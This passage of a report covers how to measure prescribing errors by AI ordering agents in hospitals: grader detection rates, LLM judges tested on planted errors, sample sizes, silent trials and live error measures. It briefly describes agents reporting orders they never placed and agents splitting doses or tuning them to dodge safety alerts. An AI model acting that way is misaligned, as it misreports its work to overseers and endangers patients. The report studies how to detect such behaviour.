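- **Omissions.** Experts can list the necessary orders for each case beforehand. Missing orders include those an agent reports as placed but never created. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, also found agents claiming clinical actions they had not taken. Software can find many of these by comparing the agent's note with its log of actions.
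- **Delays.** The study should record the time until the pharmacy releases each drug and, for urgent drugs, the time until the first dose. A hard stop that blocks a necessary drug could otherwise appear only as a prevented error.
- **New kinds of error.** An agent may split a large dose between two orders to avoid an alert. Graders who work only from a list of familiar prescribing errors might not record this.
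- **Staff time.** This includes typing, reading alerts and phone calls between pharmacists and prescribers. If one condition is slightly safer but takes twice as much pharmacist time, the hospital may have less time to check other patients' orders.

### How the format can distort the result

Errors are easier to find in structured orders than in free text. A program immediately flags an empty route field, but someone reading free text may assume "by mouth" without realising that the model left the route out. Suppose graders find 45 errors in the structured orders and 36 in the free-text orders. If they detect 90% of errors in structured orders but only 60% in free text, the true numbers are about 50 and 60, and the structured orders are safer. Researchers can measure these detection rates by planting known errors in both formats. They can also show graders all the signed orders in the same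 layout.

Free text can also look safer because it leaves decisions to the clinician. If a model writes "start apixaban", the clinician chooses the dose and may choose correctly. An order form requires the model to enter a dose, which it can get wrong. Graders should record missing doses separately from wrong ones, and note whether the model or the clinician supplied each part of the final order.

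Newer models may have seen published test cases in training, such as those in *MedAgentBench* (2025), which has been public since January 2025. A model that remembered the answers would make few errors in any condition, leaving little for the alerts or pharmacist to catch. Using recent, unpublished cases from a hospital's own records would reduce this risk.

Finally, a model may learn to choose doses that avoid the alert instead of doses that meet the patient's need. Researchers could test for this by running the same ibuprofen case twice, with the alert threshold set at 10% above the maximum dose and then at 25%. The patient's need is the same both times, so the dose should be too. If the dose rises with the threshold, the model is probably using the alert to choose it.

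The risk is greater if developers train models on the same scores. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* gives the example of Doctor-R1, a clinical agent trained with rewards from a language-model judge, based partly on safety. If such a judge overlooks one kind of error, training may not discourage that error.

### Can graders find dangerous actions?

In November 2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, by Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida, tested graders by planting errors for them to find. Two open models attempted tasks from MedAgentBench, and Ghafouri kept runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps. This gave 193 correct action records, each showing what an agent had looked up, ordered and reported.

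Ghafouri then made copies with one error each, 416 in all. Six open language models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. A judge that flagged everything would catch every error, so the main measure was:

discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags 90% of the faulty records and 10% of the originals scores 0.80. One that flags everything scores 0.

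Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct records. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data the record returned, they scored 0.81 on errors that left the final answer unchanged and 0.68 on other errors. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported patient data by 0.18. Graders in the four-condition study should therefore see the patient's record and the agent's actions, but probably not the agent's explanation.

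The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each method caught. In the last column, an error counts as caught if a majority of the six judges flagged it.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
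| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 records with a planted error in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it checks the content of an order but not whether the agent first looked up the result that the order depends on. An agent could order potassium without checking the patient's level and still pass if the dose was right. The grader also accepted 587 ordinary runs, which had no planted errors. In 9 of them, the agent was right to place no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision.

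The checker and the majority of judges together caught 97% of the planted errors. Neither used the benchmark's reference answers, which live orders don't have. They worked well together because they missed different errors. The checker had no rule for wrong codes, which the judges caught, and the judges missed many misreported values that the checker found.

Adding more judges helped much less, because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

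The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would achieve. Each faulty record contained a single error in a short task. Most of the errors weren't in drug orders, and the dose errors involved only potassium and magnesium. Ghafouri also chose the correct records partly because they passed the checker, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them, though it might on real orders. If 1% of records contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of records did.

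In the four-condition study, software could screen every order while clinicians review the flagged ones. Clinicians should also review a random sample of the unflagged orders to estimate how many errors the software missed.

### How many orders would the study need?

A small study can find no harm even if harm is fairly common. The physician who reviewed MIRA's prescriptions found no serious drug interactions in 56 patients. The usual upper limit for the true rate, p, is the rate at which a sample of 56 would contain no events only 5% of the time:

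(1 − p)^56 = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.2%

The result is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 5%, or one patient in 20. When no events occur, dividing 3 by the number of patients approximates this upper limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the physician would have needed about 300 patients without an event, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

Comparing two conditions takes more data. Suppose 2% of orders are wrong in one condition and 1% in the other. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

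orders per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the error rates are 2% and 1%, the study would need about 2,300 orders per condition, or 9,300 for all four. Other assumptions can raise the number considerably.

| Assumption | Orders per condition |
|---|---|
| 2% compared with 1%, unrelated orders | 2,300 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because the study makes three comparisons | 3,100 |
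| The same as the first row, but with eight related orders per patient | 3,900 |
| 0.2% compared with 0.1%, unrelated orders | 23,500 |

Orders for the same patient aren't independent, because an agent that overlooks failing kidneys may get several doses wrong at once. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (orders per patient − 1) × correlation. With eight orders per patient, about MIRA's average, and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. Orders signed by the same clinician are also related, which raises the required sample size further. Running one case ten times gives a better estimate for that case but doesn't replace testing ten different patients.

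Using the same cases in every condition can reduce the number of orders needed. If every error in the safer condition also occurs in the other, about 780 matched orders would be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. If errors in the two conditions are unrelated, matching doesn't reduce the number. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, and a pilot study could estimate it.

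If a study is too small, finding no significant difference doesn't show that the conditions are equally safe. Even if the true error rate in one condition was twice as high, a study with 500 orders per condition might find 10 errors in one and 5 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance alone.

### From test orders to live patients

Before an agent writes orders for real patients, the hospital has to know whether its alerts work on the agent's orders. It could adapt the Leapfrog Group's test of unsafe orders. Staff would submit each order twice, once through the ordinary screen and once through the agent's data connection, and record which warnings appeared and who received them. If a warning appeared only for the order entered through the screen, the connection bypasses that warning. Leapfrog advises hospitals that test on the live system to notify other departments, so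 that nobody fills the orders or bills for them. This would be especially important with an agent that can submit hundreds of orders in minutes.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the AI system works on live patient data but clinicians don't see its output. Ojha and colleagues ran their order-checking rules this way at the Mayo Clinic. The AI system would write its drafts to a separate store, because drafts in the record could trigger alerts or reach the pharmacy.

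Silent trials can reveal serious problems. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The live patients differed from the development group in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the hospital had changed its image format. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. An ordering agent could fail for similar reasons if the hospital changed its drug codes or began treating sicker patients.

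*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. But hospitals have little guidance on collecting this evidence. A review led by Adelaide University found no formal guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in their methods and measures, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

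US hospitals also have to involve an ethics board. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent studies typically qualify for a faster review, but the board must decide whether the software is a medical device. The guide calls for stress tests with difficult inputs before the system can influence care. For an ordering agent, difficult inputs could include records with a missing weight or two conflicting allergy lists.

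When the agent and the clinician choose different orders, either could be wrong, so an expert panel should judge both without knowing who chose which. If the agent notices a dangerous order for a real patient, someone has to be able to warn the clinician, even though the study otherwise hides the agent's output from clinicians. The hospital should decide beforehand who will give the warning.

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would correct the agent's drafts or approve them too readily. It also becomes less informative after the first order, because the patient receives the clinician's treatment instead of the agent's. On the second day, the agent is responding to the effects of drugs it may not have chosen.

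A small supervised study can begin to fill these gaps. The first could involve one ward and a few low-risk drugs, with a clinician and a pharmacist reviewing every draft order before release. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a similar step, Google's feasibility study of AMIE with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, though that study concerned diagnostic conversations rather than drug orders.

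After that, the hospital could randomise wards or clinicians. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a clinician who used the agent for one patient might prescribe differently for the next. If the hospital wants every ward to have the agent eventually, it can introduce the agent to wards in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison, as the Australian children's hospital did with order entry.

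The trial needs stopping rules that the hospital sets in advance. One rule could pause the trial after any death or permanent injury that the agent may have caused. Another could limit the number of serious errors. Suppose the hospital accepts one serious error per 1,000 orders and decides to pause if there are four or more in the first 1,000. If the true rate is one per 1,000, the trial has about a 2% chance of pausing unnecessarily. If the true rate is five per 1,000, it has about a 74% chance of pausing, so the rule would miss about a quarter of systems that dangerous. A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous systems but cause more unnecessary pauses. The hospital also needs a rule for delays, which were the reason for stopping the warfarin trial in Philadelphia.

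Utah's renewal pilot also proceeds in stages, but its published results include no comparison with similar patients who renew the usual way. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that no adverse events had been linked to the system, but it is hard to know how many to expect without that comparison.

### Finding errors in live orders

In a live trial, clinicians can't review hundreds of thousands of orders by hand. The retract-and-reorder measure finds one kind of error automatically, orders for the wrong patient. Software searches the EHR's activity log for this sequence:

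1. A clinician places an order.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, that clinician places the same order for a different patient.

The rate is the number of these sequences divided by the total number of orders. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) introduced the measure and used it in a randomised trial of ways to prevent wrong-patient errors. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that more than 76.2% of these sequences are real wrong-patient errors.

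Researchers established this by phoning clinicians soon after the event, and also learned why the errors happened. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that interruptions caused 80.6% of the errors and clicking on the wrong name in a list caused only 10.6%. Earlier focus groups and surveys had blamed these misclicks.

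Because the measure is automatic, it can be used in very large trials. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) tested US advice that clinicians should have only one patient's record open at a time. The trial randomised 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records, and they placed 12.1 million orders. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians allowed four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so the trial was a weaker test than its size suggests.

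Spector and colleagues have extended the method to wrong doses, routes and frequencies. The software finds orders that a clinician cancels within 30 minutes and replaces within another 10 minutes, for the same patient, with one field changed. In a preliminary analysis of wrong frequencies, 130 of 151 of these events (86%) were real errors. A change can also be harmless, such as an insulin dose that goes from 29 to 30 units. A trial using the frequency measure would need about 61,000 orders, before allowing for related orders.

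The measure needs changes before it can count an AI agent's errors. The standard search excludes computer-generated orders, so it could miss all the agent's orders. It also finds only errors that someone notices quickly, so an agent that never rechecked its work would have a perfect score. An agent that kept changing a dose until an alert disappeared would produce many apparent dose errors.

A better version would measure how often a clinician or pharmacist cancels and replaces an agent's order. Spector and colleagues suggest a similar measure for doctors in training, whose supervisors sometimes cancel and correct their orders. But this rate would also fall if clinicians and pharmacists checked less carefully, so the hospital would need to audit a random sample of unchanged orders and separately track the errors that reached patients.
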